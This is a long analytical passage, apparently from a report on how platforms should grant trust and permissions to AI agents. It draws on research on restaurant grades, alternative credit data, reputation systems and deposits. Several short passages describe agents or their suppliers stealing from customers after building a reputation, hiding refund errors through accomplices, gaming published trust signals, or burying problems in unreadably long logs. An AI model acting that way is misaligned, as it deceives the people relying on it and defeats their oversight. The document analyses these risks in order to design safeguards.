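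The best-known evidence from a real market comes from restaurants. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and within weeks the county decided that restaurants should display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection. From January 1998 inspectors gave every restaurant a card showing its grade: A for a score of 90 or more, B for 80 to 89, and C for 70 to 79. Below 70, the card showed only the score. Each city in the county could choose when to make display compulsory, and until it did, display was voluntary. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared voluntary and compulsory display using inspection scores and tax records for 13,544 restaurants.

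Before hygiene grade cards, a cleaner kitchen didn't bring a restaurant more revenue. With compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% for a restaurant with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average one. It rose by about 0.7% with a B and fell by about 1% with a C. Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points. This is roughly what one would expect from Lundberg and Startz's argument when buyers can suddenly see quality.

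Where display was voluntary, customers didn't punish restaurants for showing no grade. Revenue rose by 3.3% for restaurants with an A, and Jin and Leslie found no significant difference between restaurants with an A, a B, a C or no card. They suggest that news reports had stressed the compulsory rule without explaining that it didn't yet apply everywhere. Customers who saw no card may have assumed that the restaurant hadn't been inspected yet, which would have let a restaurant with a B hide among those with nothing to show, as in Dye's model. The supplier of an opaque agent could hide in the same way as long as many honest suppliers have no logs to share.

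Yet restaurants' inspection scores also rose where display was voluntary, by 3.25 points. Jin and Leslie point out that those restaurants may have expected their city to make display compulsory soon. If so, a platform that announces a ceiling a year ahead could get developers to improve their agents and logs before it takes effect.

The scores are open to doubt. After the grade cards were introduced, a large spike appeared at exactly 90, the lowest score for an A, and Jin and Leslie think inspectors were overlooking a violation to help restaurants that would otherwise have just missed the grade. An auditor who knows that one more point will raise an agent's ceiling may also overlook a problem. To show that kitchens had become cleaner, Jin and Leslie used hospital records, and estimated that compulsory display cut admissions for food-related illness by 20%.

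That estimate hasn't held up. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended Jin and Leslie's hospital data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009 and added reports of illnesses that didn't lead to a hospital stay. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit Southern California just before the original data began. The outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch, was dying down when Los Angeles introduced grade cards. Salmonella cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles in 1998, but by about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. When Ho and colleagues ran the original analysis on the rest of Southern California as if it had introduced cards, they found the same apparent effect there.

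Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They still found a marked fall in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but no statistically significant fall compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread to neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that such a spread should have started in Los Angeles and reached other counties gradually, because inspectors needed months to inspect more than 20,000 restaurants. But the same fall appeared across ten counties within the first quarter of 1998, which the outbreak explains much better.

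Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that customers respond to posted grades and ignored missing ones still stands. It is less certain how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens rather than generous inspectors.

Silence can also be a sign of confidence. Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary restaurant grades in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that restaurants posted their grade online after only 58% of later inspections. The better A restaurants posted less often than those that had barely earned an A, apparently because they felt no need to prove themselves. A well-known company might likewise keep its agent's logs closed because customers already trust it. A ceiling that applied equally to everyone would force that company to open the logs or lose permissions. Exempting well-known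 companies would put the whole burden on newcomers.

A milder remedy is to make the missing information more noticeable. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with Yelp and San Francisco that put hygiene scores on restaurants' review pages. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. A warning shown only on the pages of the worst-scoring restaurants cut intentions to buy by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to get a second warning. A platform could similarly label an agent whose actions nobody can inspect, and let each shop decide how to respond.

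### How people grant permissions to agents

Programmers who use AI agents already make decisions of this kind, because a coding agent often asks before it changes a file or runs a command. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

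Some interviewees treat missing evidence as a warning. One steps in when an agent claims to have done something "but doesn't show me the changes". Another feels more in control with open-source tools, which make it easier to see where data goes. But poor visibility doesn't usually stop people from using agents. Only 27% of respondents called agents transparent, and 63% called them partly or conditionally so. A similar share had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it claimed. One interviewee trusted the tool but added, "that doesn't mean it does what it claims to".

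Permissions seem to depend more on what could go wrong. Of the respondents, 98% were more willing to allow read-only access, and more than 80% were more willing when access was clearly bounded or the agent worked in an isolated environment. About 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data. Reputation mattered too, since 57% were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor. Reliance on reputation helps established firms whether or not their agents are open.

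Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through their own contacts and social media, and relied on what people said about themselves. They also couldn't compare answers by tool, so the results don't show whether more transparent agents received more permissions.

The survey gives a stronger reason to doubt that individual users will enforce a penalty for silence. A third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests. Software can enforce a rule without fatigue, but somebody still has to write the rule. In an experiment by Yan that Salerno and colleagues describe, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Those who could set standing rules in advance mostly chose to have the agent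 ask them each time, and their rules stopped less overreach than case-by-case approval or automated review. A ceiling set by each user may therefore be much weaker than one set by a platform.

More evidence also helps only if someone looks at it. Although 58% of respondents wanted permanent logs, 42% said they sometimes skim or skip an agent's reasoning because they are short of time, tired or overwhelmed by the amount. Salerno and colleagues recommend highlighting important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent used. A ceiling that rewards developers just for having a log gives them no reason to highlight these things, and a developer with something to hide could meet the requirement by handing over a log too long for anyone to read in full.

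## What lenders learned from alternative data

A platform that accepts only logs as evidence keeps all developers without logs at the trust ceiling, even if they have other evidence. Lenders long treated people without a credit history in much the same way. Many lenders have since tried alternative data, and researchers have measured how well it predicts repayment and which borrowers benefit from it.

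### Clues from a purchase or a phone

In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) studied a German online furniture shop that ships goods before collecting payment, so each sale is a small loan. Their data cover 270,399 purchases between October 2015 and December 2016, averaging about €320. For 94% of these purchases, a credit bureau had a score for the customer. The shop also had ten clues that customers leave by visiting a website and registering, which Berg and colleagues call a digital footprint. Among customers with a credit score, 5.1% of those who mistyped their email address failed to pay, compared with 0.9% of the rest. The rate was 2.0% for purchases between midnight and 6 a.m. and 0.85% for purchases in the evening.

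In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, Björkegren and Grissen (2017) worked with a South American phone company that was moving customers from prepaid plans to monthly bills, which gave each customer about $30 of credit. They had records of when and where 7,068 customers called or texted, but not the content. From these records they computed about 5,500 indicators, such as whether a customer's phone use followed a monthly cycle, as it might for somebody with a salary. About 11% of the customers defaulted, and 15% had no file at the credit bureau.

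The table shows how well each kind of evidence ranked customers by risk when tested on people outside the model's training data. It uses the same scale as Blattner and Nelson's mortgage study, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | Bureau data alone | New evidence alone | Both together | New evidence, for people the bureau couldn't score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues | 0.680 | 0.688 | 0.728 | 0.683 |
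| Björkegren and Grissen | 0.51–0.57 | 0.61–0.76 | Slightly better than phone data alone | 0.63–0.77 |

In both studies, the alternative data predicted repayment at least as well as the credit bureau's data, and worked about equally well for people without a usable credit record. In Germany, the two sources were almost uncorrelated, so each revealed risks that the other missed. In South America, the bureau's data predicted so little that adding it to the phone records hardly improved the predictions.

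The German shop began using the footprint on 19 October 2015. It had already been using the bureau score for one set of purchases, mostly above €1,100, so the footprint was the main change for that set. The approval rate for these purchases rose from 39.0% to 40.1%, and the default rate fell from 3.62% to 2.33%. The shop couldn't charge risky customers more, so prices didn't change. This is a before-and-after comparison, but defaults on German consumer loans as a whole showed no trend over the period. Berg and colleagues estimate that the shop saved roughly €35,000 a month.

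For customers without a score, approvals stayed at about 10% and defaults fell from 11.65% to 6.44%. The footprint changed which of these customers got credit, but not how many. The shop said it could not have kept lending to them at the old default rate, so without the footprint they would probably have got no credit at all.

Björkegren and Grissen could only calculate what the phone company might have gained. If the company had accepted the half of customers with bureau files whom the bureau's score rated safer, 9.7% of them would have defaulted, compared with 8.3% if it had used phone records to choose the half. Customers with no file whom the phone records rated equally safe had a default rate of 6.6%. The study doesn't cover prices. The company later adopted a similar scoring system.

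Björkegren and Grissen could make these comparisons because the company had deliberately accepted many kinds of customer to learn how risky they were. A platform would likewise have to deliberately accept many kinds of agent before it could know which kinds of evidence can replace a log.

It would also have to keep checking. When Björkegren and Grissen trained a standard model on earlier customers and tested it on later ones, its accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.60, because it had partly learned patterns specific to particular weeks. A version that compared customers only with others who switched in the same week scored 0.62 on the earlier group and 0.64 on the later one. Clues that identify good agents this year may likewise depend on the models suppliers are using.

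### Good borrowers with low scores

The US lending platform Upstart uses education and job history as well as credit reports to decide on personal loans. In *Invisible Primes*, Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022) compared its decisions with those of a more traditional model that Upstart had developed with the CFPB for regulatory reporting. According to the published version, Upstart approves 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject, and it offers them lower rates. The borrowers who benefit most are the "invisible primes", who have short credit histories and low scores but rarely default.

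In the 2022 draft, Di Maggio and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the gain in accuracy to the extra data and one third to a more sophisticated algorithm. To check whether the loans were good for borrowers, they compared applicants just on either side of Upstart's automatic cutoffs, which exclude anyone whose debts exceed 50% of income or who filed for bankruptcy in the past 36 months. Those who could get a loan ended up in better financial health. Loans to people with low scores earned Upstart no less than its other loans.

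Carmichael works for Upstart, although the company's agreement with the researchers protected their independence. The traditional model only approximates what other lenders would have done. The approximation may be generous, because a simpler model from a large bank would have rejected every Upstart borrower with a score below 660.

If all lenders adopted Upstart's approach, the applicants whom only the traditional model would accept would lose out. They tend to be older, with longer credit histories, and are less likely to have been to college. Using degrees replaces one kind of statistical discrimination with another, because a degree is partly evidence about a group, while a bank account shows what one person did with their money.

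FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research organization, worked with six lending firms to study bank-account data, also called cash-flow data. The data helped to assess applicants with no credit history and to distinguish between borrowers whom traditional scores ranked alike. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a newer FinRegLab study, tested several models' predictions against accounts that consumers opened in 2018 and 2019. A machine-learning model that combined credit-bureau and cash-flow data was the most accurate for every subgroup. At most risk levels, it also approved the most people overall and in most subgroups. These approvals were simulated and don't show what interest rates the borrowers would have paid.

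In the FinRegLab study, machine learning with bureau data alone generally ranked second, so the algorithm mattered as well as the data. The published version of *Invisible Primes* finds that better algorithms help most where credit reports are already detailed, which suggests why the balance between the two might vary. For thin files, most of the gain comes from new data, as Blattner and Nelson's results suggest.

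Among borrowers, small businesses are probably the closest comparison to new suppliers of AI agents. FinRegLab's *Sharpening the Focus* (2025) covers more than 38,000 loans that two online lenders made between February 2015 and January 2024. According to FinRegLab, cash-flow data made risk estimates more accurate, particularly for young companies and owners short of money. *Cash Flow Underwriting with Bank Transaction Data* (2025) reports a much larger gain in Malaysia, where adding features from bank statements to application data raised accuracy from 0.672 to 0.850. The size of that gain is uncertain because the study had only 611 loans.

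Lenders also need the means to use such data. Mission-based lenders, which exist to serve businesses that banks neglect, often lack the resources and technology to change their systems. FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Underwriting Models & Cash-Flow Data* project published a follow-up report in 2026 on how banks manage these models. A small shop may likewise accept only logs because it lacks the means to evaluate anything else.

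### Better prediction, uneven gains

More accurate prediction doesn't help everyone. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues predicted defaults on US mortgages with a traditional statistical model and then with machine learning. Machine learning was more accurate, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from it. In their model of the mortgage market, approvals would probably rise for every group, but average interest rates could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. Rates would also vary more within each group.

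Approvals and average prices can rise together. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with an expected default rate above 8% and charges the others according to their risk. Using its old model, it estimates the risk at 5% for six of ten borrowers and 10% for the other four, so it accepts six. With a better model, it learns that three of the six have a 2% risk and three have a 7% risk. Of the other four, two have a 7.5% risk and two have a 12.5% risk. The lender now accepts eight people, whose average risk is 5.25%. Three of the original six pay less, the other three pay more although they did nothing wrong, and two people get a loan for the first time.

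Fuster and colleagues improved the method, not the data, so their result doesn't show that alternative data widens gaps. It does show that a platform shouldn't judge a new kind of evidence only by its overall accuracy. If large suppliers can provide detailed evidence and small ones can't, using that evidence could improve the platform's decisions on average and still leave good small suppliers worse off.

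### What happens when information disappears

Governments have sometimes banned the use of information that seemed unfair. Several US states have barred employers from checking job applicants' credit reports. Critics thought the checks put minority applicants at a disadvantage because their credit is worse on average. *Deleting a Signal* (Bartik and Nelson, 2025) found that the bans reduced Black job-seekers' job-finding rate by 3 percentage points and made those who were hired 4 points more likely to lose their jobs involuntarily.

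Bartik and Nelson attribute this to the screening tools employers still had, such as interviews. They estimate that these tools are about 60% noisier for Black applicants than for white ones. Without credit reports, employers therefore knew much less about Black applicants but only somewhat less about white ones.

The model of noisy signals shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two groups of applicants both have an average quality of 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Credit reports measure quality with a noise of 10 in both groups, while interviews have a noise of 10 for the first group and 16 for the second. An employer hires anyone whose estimated quality is at least 58.

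| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in interviews | 10 | 16 |
| Share hired using reports and interviews | 16% | 15% |
| Share hired using interviews alone | 13% | 7% |

The second group loses more than half of its jobs under the ban, although its credit reports are as good as the first group's. In the working-paper version of *Deleting a Signal*, Bartik and Nelson stress that the harm depends on how precise the lost information is compared with the remaining information, and not necessarily on group averages. A group with worse credit on average can therefore lose from a ban on credit checks.

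Other research on the bans is less negative. Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, found that the bans raised the job-finding rate of unemployed people who had recently struggled to pay their bills by about 28%, and that those who found work kept it longer. Shoag (2016), in *No More Credit Score*, found that employment rose in the areas with the lowest credit scores, but that employers started asking for more education and experience. People under 22, Black workers and people with fairly low scores did relatively worse. *Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* estimates that job postings fell by 5.5% in the occupations the bans covered.

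These findings are compatible. The bans seem to have helped people whose credit reports would have counted against them, at the expense of people whose reports would have helped them. Many of the latter belonged to a group that the bans' supporters had also hoped to protect.

Chile removed information on a much larger scale. In 2012 it made credit bureaus stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of its adults. Andres Liberman, Christopher Neilson, Luis Opazo and Seth Zimmerman studied the results in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*. Lenders could no longer tell many defaulters from people who had repaid, so their risk estimates for both groups moved towards the average. People who now looked safer borrowed 11.8% more, people who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less, and total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Predicted risk rose most for poorer people with short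 borrowing histories who had not defaulted. Zimmerman concludes in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that "policies that restrict information" often "hurt the kinds of people you intend to help".

The United States had a milder case in 2017, when credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from consumers' files. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that people who lost such a record were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later. Their card limits rose by 6%, but so did their card debt. Among people who had never had such a record, credit moved away from those in parts of the market where the records had been common, because lenders could no longer tell them apart from people who had one.

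### Privacy, proxies and gaming

One objection to alternative data is that it exposes people's private lives. Phone records show where people sleep and whom they call, and a digital footprint takes no effort or consent to collect. In VoxEU's *Digital footprints and credit scoring*, Berg and colleagues warn that such concerns grow as people connect more devices and lenders use more of the data. Björkegren and Grissen reply that a lender can train its model on anonymous records, score only people who agree to it, and leave out sensitive details such as a customer's contacts, and that it needs to see only the final score.

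Consent is a weaker safeguard if lenders treat a refusal as a bad sign. The German shop had no reason to do so. Among its customers with a credit score, the 14% who blocked tracking defaulted at about the same rate as the others (0.88% versus 0.94%). But these customers were probably not hiding anything from a lender. If people knew that blocking tracking could affect their credit, those with bad digital footprints would have more reason to block it, and blocking would become a better predictor of default.

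A single number could also be a compromise for agents. An auditor could read a supplier's log and report only the agent's error rate, so the shop would learn what it needed without seeing other customers' messages.

Alternative data may also act as a proxy for traits that the law forbids lenders to use. An iPhone is a good sign of a high income, and one German email provider in the study is known for its older, richer customers. Berg and colleagues reply that the footprint was only weakly related to age, gender and postcode, and that controlling for age, gender and region barely changed their results. For some customers without a credit score, the footprint also replaced a cruder proxy the shop had used before, the area where they lived. But the researchers didn't test for ethnicity, so their reply covers only some of the relevant traits. Expensive certificates or hosting could similarly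 show that an agent's supplier is wealthy rather than careful.

The third objection, gaming, is the most serious for agents. Borrowers who know what lenders look at can change it, and a clue that anyone can fake for free eventually becomes useless to lenders. Berg and colleagues reply that most of the footprint's value comes from things that cost money to change, such as a phone, or that need thought at every purchase, such as when to shop. A model trained on the first months of their data was also still about as accurate at the end of 2016.

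That reply depends heavily on habits. In their own breakdown, the clues that cost money to change add only 2.3 percentage points to the accuracy of the full footprint, while the others add 8.3. The test over time doesn't resolve this either, because customers had little reason to suspect that a typing mistake affected their credit. Björkegren and Grissen suggest choosing indicators that are hard to manipulate and making the model more complex, which should make manipulation harder for people who don't know the formula.

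Software is easier to change than a person's habits. If a platform published the clues it used to identify good agents, a supplier could adjust its agent to match them in an afternoon and roll out the change to every customer. Useful alternative evidence therefore has to be hard for a bad agent or a dishonest supplier to produce. This rules out most equivalents of a digital footprint, but not records held by an independent business that bore the cost of the agent's mistakes.

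### What a log-only ceiling discards

A trust ceiling that can be raised only by providing logs works like a ban on credit checks, because it stops the relying party from acting on other information. This mainly harms good suppliers that can't provide logs but could have proved themselves another way.

The shop estimated that the opaque agent that scored 80 with a noise of 20 had a quality of 56, below the 65 it requires for refunds. If the shop gets a second, independent reading of 80 with a noise of only 10, perhaps from another business's refund accounts, the weight on the agent's own evidence rises from 0.2 to 0.56 and the estimate rises to about 67. The shop would then approve the agent, whereas under a log-only ceiling it would still refuse it. Across all opaque agents, the second reading raises the share that qualify from one in 2,500 to about one in 45. One in 21 open agents qualify,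 so a log still helps, but much of its advantage came from the lack of any other evidence about opaque agents.

The second reading must not share the first one's errors, such as overpayments that customers of both businesses don't report. A platform may also have good reason to prefer a simple rule, since each extra kind of evidence needs checking and creates another way to cheat. A log-only ceiling is easiest to defend when only a log could reveal the failure the platform fears.

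In other cases the platform could state what it needs to know, such as whether the agent makes refund mistakes that nobody reports, and accept any good enough evidence. Established firms may prefer the narrower rule. Berg and colleagues expected that banks threatened by new lenders might lobby for stricter limits on digital footprints, and a supplier that already has good logs has a similar reason to want the platform to accept only logs.

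## Reputation and deposits as substitutes for inspecting an agent

A developer that can't or won't let the shop inspect its agent can instead offer a good reputation, which it would lose by misbehaving, or a deposit, which it would forfeit. The shop learns little from either about how the agent works. Both give the developer a reason to behave well, and a deposit can also pay for the damage if the agent goes wrong.

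### Names that can be replaced

A reputation gives a developer a reason to behave well only if the developer can't abandon it. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed what happens when people on the internet can change their names for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the history of every name, but not who is behind a new one.

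When names are permanent, players can cooperate with everybody except those who have just cheated, so nobody gains by cheating. But a player who can change names freely can cheat, collect 2 points instead of 1, and come back as a newcomer whom everybody trusts. Established players can deter this by cheating newcomers. A newcomer who meets one then gets −1 point instead of 1, so changing names leaves a player 2 points worse off. That outweighs the 1 point gained by cheating, as long as the player is likely enough to stay for another round.

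Honest newcomers are therefore distrusted because of offences that other people might commit. Friedman and Resnick proved that if a few players are malicious, or make occasional mistakes, no stable convention achieves much more cooperation than distrusting every newcomer. This includes the convention of distrusting newcomers only after an established player has cheated. A platform may give new agents few permissions because anyone can start again under a new name, not because it is prejudiced or overcautious.

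*Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011) finds a similar trade-off in a model with four levels of reputation. Starting newcomers at a higher level makes the community better off, but it also means a member with a bad record gains more by rejoining as a newcomer. Hood's neutral starting score has the same weakness, because an operator whose agent has fallen well below that score would do better to re-register the agent under a new domain.

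Unlike a trust ceiling, dues end, and the newcomer then gets the same treatment as everybody else. The risk that participants will replace their identities therefore justifies a low starting level of trust but not a permanent limit.

Friedman and Resnick discuss two ways to spare newcomers from initial distrust. An entry fee makes a new name expensive enough for others to trust it at once, but it keeps out people who would gain too little to cover the fee. The other way is a once-in-a-lifetime identifier, where an issuer gives each person a single pseudonym for each field of activity and standard encryption can keep it separate from their real name. For agents, the identifier would have to belong to the developer, who can create any number of agents. The platform would know that two agents had the same owner without knowing who it was. This requires very little observability and costs a small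 developer no more than a large one. But somebody must check that each developer applies only once, and founding another company is easy in many countries.

### When betrayal pays

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this problem for AI agents. An agent has a reputation level F, which measures how well customers rate it, and a maturity M, which measures how much evidence supports the rating. Both run from 0 to 1. Together they determine how much business customers entrust to the agent, which in the paper's numerical examples is

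v(F, M) = √(F × M)

An agent with perfect ratings but a maturity of 0.01 gets a tenth of the business of an agent with the same ratings and a long history. In each period, the agent's controller can either serve customers honestly for a fee or cheat them once and keep part of their money. After cheating, the controller pays a reset cost and starts again with a reputation near zero.

Suppose customers entrust $1,000 a month to an agent with the best possible reputation. With the paper's baseline figures, the controller can earn $60 a month honestly or steal $700. A restart costs $50 and leaves the agent with about $10 of business a month. If reputations change very slowly and the controller values each month's income 10% less than the previous month's, honesty is worth $600 (60/0.1). Betrayal is worth about $655 (700 − 50, plus about $5 from the restarted business), so the controller steals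 the money.

| Monthly business | Loss of value per month of waiting | Stake | Value of honesty | Value of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 10% | None | $180 | $165 |
| $1,000 | 10% | None | $600 | $655 |
| $1,000 | 5% | None | $1,200 | $661 |
| $1,000 | 10% | $100 | $570 | $555 |

The agent with $300 of business stays honest, but the one with $1,000 doesn't. A better reputation raises both the future income that a controller would lose by stealing and the amount it can steal now, and here the second effect is larger. A shop that raises an agent's limits as its reputation improves may therefore make theft more tempting, even though the reputation was supposed to deter it.

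When reputations change slowly and there is no stake, temptation grows with reputation if

θ > f / (1 − β)

where θ is the share of the money that the controller can steal, f is the fee as a share of the business, and β is the value of next month's income relative to this month's. In the first two rows of the table, θ is 0.7 and f/(1 − β) is 0.6. In the third row, the controller is more patient, f/(1 − β) is 1.2, and a better reputation strengthens the reason to be honest. Reputation is thus most likely to be enough when fees are high compared with what can be stolen, when the controller is patient, and when starting again is expensive. Gatta and colleagues also point out that β is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often. An incumbent with steady trade is therefore easier to trust than an entrant with occasional customers, even if the people running both are equally scrupulous.

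In the last row, the controller posts a stake of 10% of the agent's business and loses it after a betrayal. This makes honesty the better choice, but tying up the money costs 3% a month, which lowers the value of honest work from $600 to $570. The paper also proves that, for agents that always behave honestly, a larger stake never increases the controller's spending on quality and may reduce it, because each extra customer is worth less. It therefore recommends the smallest stake that prevents betrayal and suggests paying interest on it.

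The model concerns deliberate theft and has not been fitted to real agents. A developer that doesn't know its agent makes mistakes won't respond to the threat in the same way. The threat also depends on somebody noticing the theft. If the shop's customers keep quiet about overpayments, the controller of an opaque agent can direct them to accomplices and keep its reputation. A shop that relies on reputation instead of inspecting the agent's reasoning still needs to see the results clearly.

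### What an open registry recorded

ERC-8004 is a public standard for registering agents and collecting feedback about them on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's owner or authorized operator can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains from the launch in late January 2026 to 13 May, along with about 155,000 pieces of feedback.

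| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid registration file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

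*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October. Most were placeholders, so the total is a poor measure of how many agents are at work. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations didn't link to a file describing the agent. Placeholders aren't necessarily fraudulent, since some platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out later.

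Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from a common source. A shared source doesn't prove coordination, because one company can fund accounts for many unrelated customers. But reviewers in the largest groups also rated one agent after another with the same scores and labels, which looks more like software than independent customers. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

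The scores were also easy to manipulate, because the registry's own summary function takes a plain average and accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would give limited protection, because the median agent needed only one more perfect rating to pass 90. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of the rating. An incumbent could use the same method to ruin an entrant's score for less than a cent.

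ERC-8004's designers warn against using the raw average of ratings and expect other services to rate and filter the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that these services didn't yet exist, but didn't measure whether anyone lost money by relying on the scores. They recommend tying each rating to a real payment or task, using the median instead of the average, and making it cost more to influence a score as the money at stake grows.

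A better formula alone won't solve the problem. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation rule (one that treats all accounts alike) can withstand one person posing as many. Some asymmetric rules can, and these start from particular accounts that somebody already trusts. That makes it harder for strangers to cheat, but also harder to get in.

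### What a deposit covers

A deposit can protect the shop even if it has no idea whether the agent is any good. Suppose the second supplier leaves money with the shop, which may keep as much of it as the agent's wrong refunds cost. The deposit has to cover everything that could go wrong before the shop finds out:

deposit = largest possible loss per day × days until mistakes come to light

If the shop caps refunds at $500 a day and mistakes take 30 days to surface, it needs a $15,000 deposit. If the supplier provides a log that reveals mistakes within a day, $500 is enough. With a deposit requirement, the developer can decide whether secrecy is worth putting up the extra $14,500, whereas a ceiling would forbid the action altogether.

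The deposit costs more for a company that borrows at a higher rate. A start-up that borrows at 20% a year would pay $3,000 a year for the larger deposit of $15,000, while an established company that borrows at 5% would pay $750. Opening the log would save the start-up $2,900 a year and the established company $725. The deposit therefore gives the start-up a stronger incentive to open its log, while the established company can more easily afford to keep its log closed. A start-up that can neither borrow $15,000 nor produce a log is no better off than under a ceiling.

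A deposit can also separate good agents from bad ones, among suppliers that can afford it. In the earlier example of $200 refunds, good agents got one in 1,000 wrong and bad ones one in ten. A supplier that had to cover the mistakes would pay an average of 20 cents per refund for a good agent and $20 for a bad one. A supplier that knew its agent was bad wouldn't offer it unless the shop paid more than $20 a refund. The shop wouldn't need to inspect either agent, but somebody would have to decide which refunds were wrong. If the shop both holds the deposit and judges the mistakes, it has a reason to find too many.

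A deposit works badly when the damage is much larger than the deposit or hard to express in money. If an agent publishes the shop's customer records, a $15,000 deposit won't make them private again.

AgentValve uses a network of trust, instead of a refundable deposit, to limit buyers' losses when they pay unfamiliar agents. Each account extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to certain others. A payment goes through only if the chains of trust from the buyer to the seller have enough unused capacity, which the system reserves until the buyer gives feedback or a deadline passes. If honest accounts have two links to a fraudster's accounts, each with a limit of $10, they can lose at most $20 in total, even if the fraudster creates thousands of accounts that trust one another without limit. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the bound.

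A new seller buys its first link from one of several accounts that the system trusts from the start. A nonrefundable fee of $50 buys $50 of room, so a thief who pays it can't profit by stealing $50. This protection weakens as the seller succeeds, because each satisfied buyer adds a link worth the amount of the purchase. After ten good sales of $50, the seller has $550 of room for a $50 fee. The possible loss is still limited, but the seller now faces the temptation that Gatta and colleagues describe.

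Zhang and colleagues also have to assume that the initially trusted accounts are honest and that their budget has room for the newcomer. Processing a common payment costs between 4 and 21 cents, which is reasonable for a $50 purchase but not for the tiny payments that agents often make. The limit covers only payments, not harm that an agent does with access a buyer has given it.

### Secured credit cards

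Banks offer people a similar arrangement with secured credit cards. The cardholder leaves a deposit with the bank, often equal to the card's limit, then uses the card and pays the bill like anyone else. The Philadelphia Fed's *Secured Credit Cards* reports that about half of new holders have no credit score, and that the rest tend to score lower than people with ordinary cards. Once the cardholder has a history of on-time payments, the bank may "graduate" the account by returning the deposit and converting the card to an ordinary one.

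People without a credit score tend to graduate from these cards faster and more often than people who already had a score, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Secured Card Market Update*. *Top of the Class*, another Philadelphia Fed study, compared graduates with similar people who had opened an ordinary card directly. It found that many graduates went on using credit responsibly and that graduates as a group were generally no riskier than the comparison group.

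These results don't show how many people become good borrowers because of a secured card. Banks choose who graduates, so the graduates are the customers who had already done well. Success rates may also differ widely between banks. Danner's *KeyBank Reports Successes with Its Secured Card Program* gives the bank's own figure of 95% graduating within 24 months, which is not a neutral estimate for the whole market.

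The cards have also become expensive for people who don't pay the full bill each month. The share of new secured cards with an interest rate of at least 25% rose from 2% in 2015 to about 80% in 2022. But annual fees had almost disappeared by 2022, when only about 4% of new cards charged one. Low entry costs matter because someone who can't afford the deposit can't build the record.

A platform could copy the graduation step from secured credit cards by returning part of an opaque agent's deposit as its record grows. Repaying a secured card is good evidence that a borrower will repay an ordinary one, because the task is the same and the bank sees every missed payment. The agent's record would be equally useful only if the platform could detect the agent's mistakes as reliably as the bank detects missed payments.

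### Agents without a history

Recent proposals differ in how a new agent gets its first chance. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives ratings from past payments. Its data cover 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, made over 157 days through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. The median payment was one cent. Suppose a shop already pays supplier A, and another business pays both A and supplier B. Anduin treats that business's payments to B as a recommendation of B to the shop, and limits the recommendation by how much the business has spent with A.

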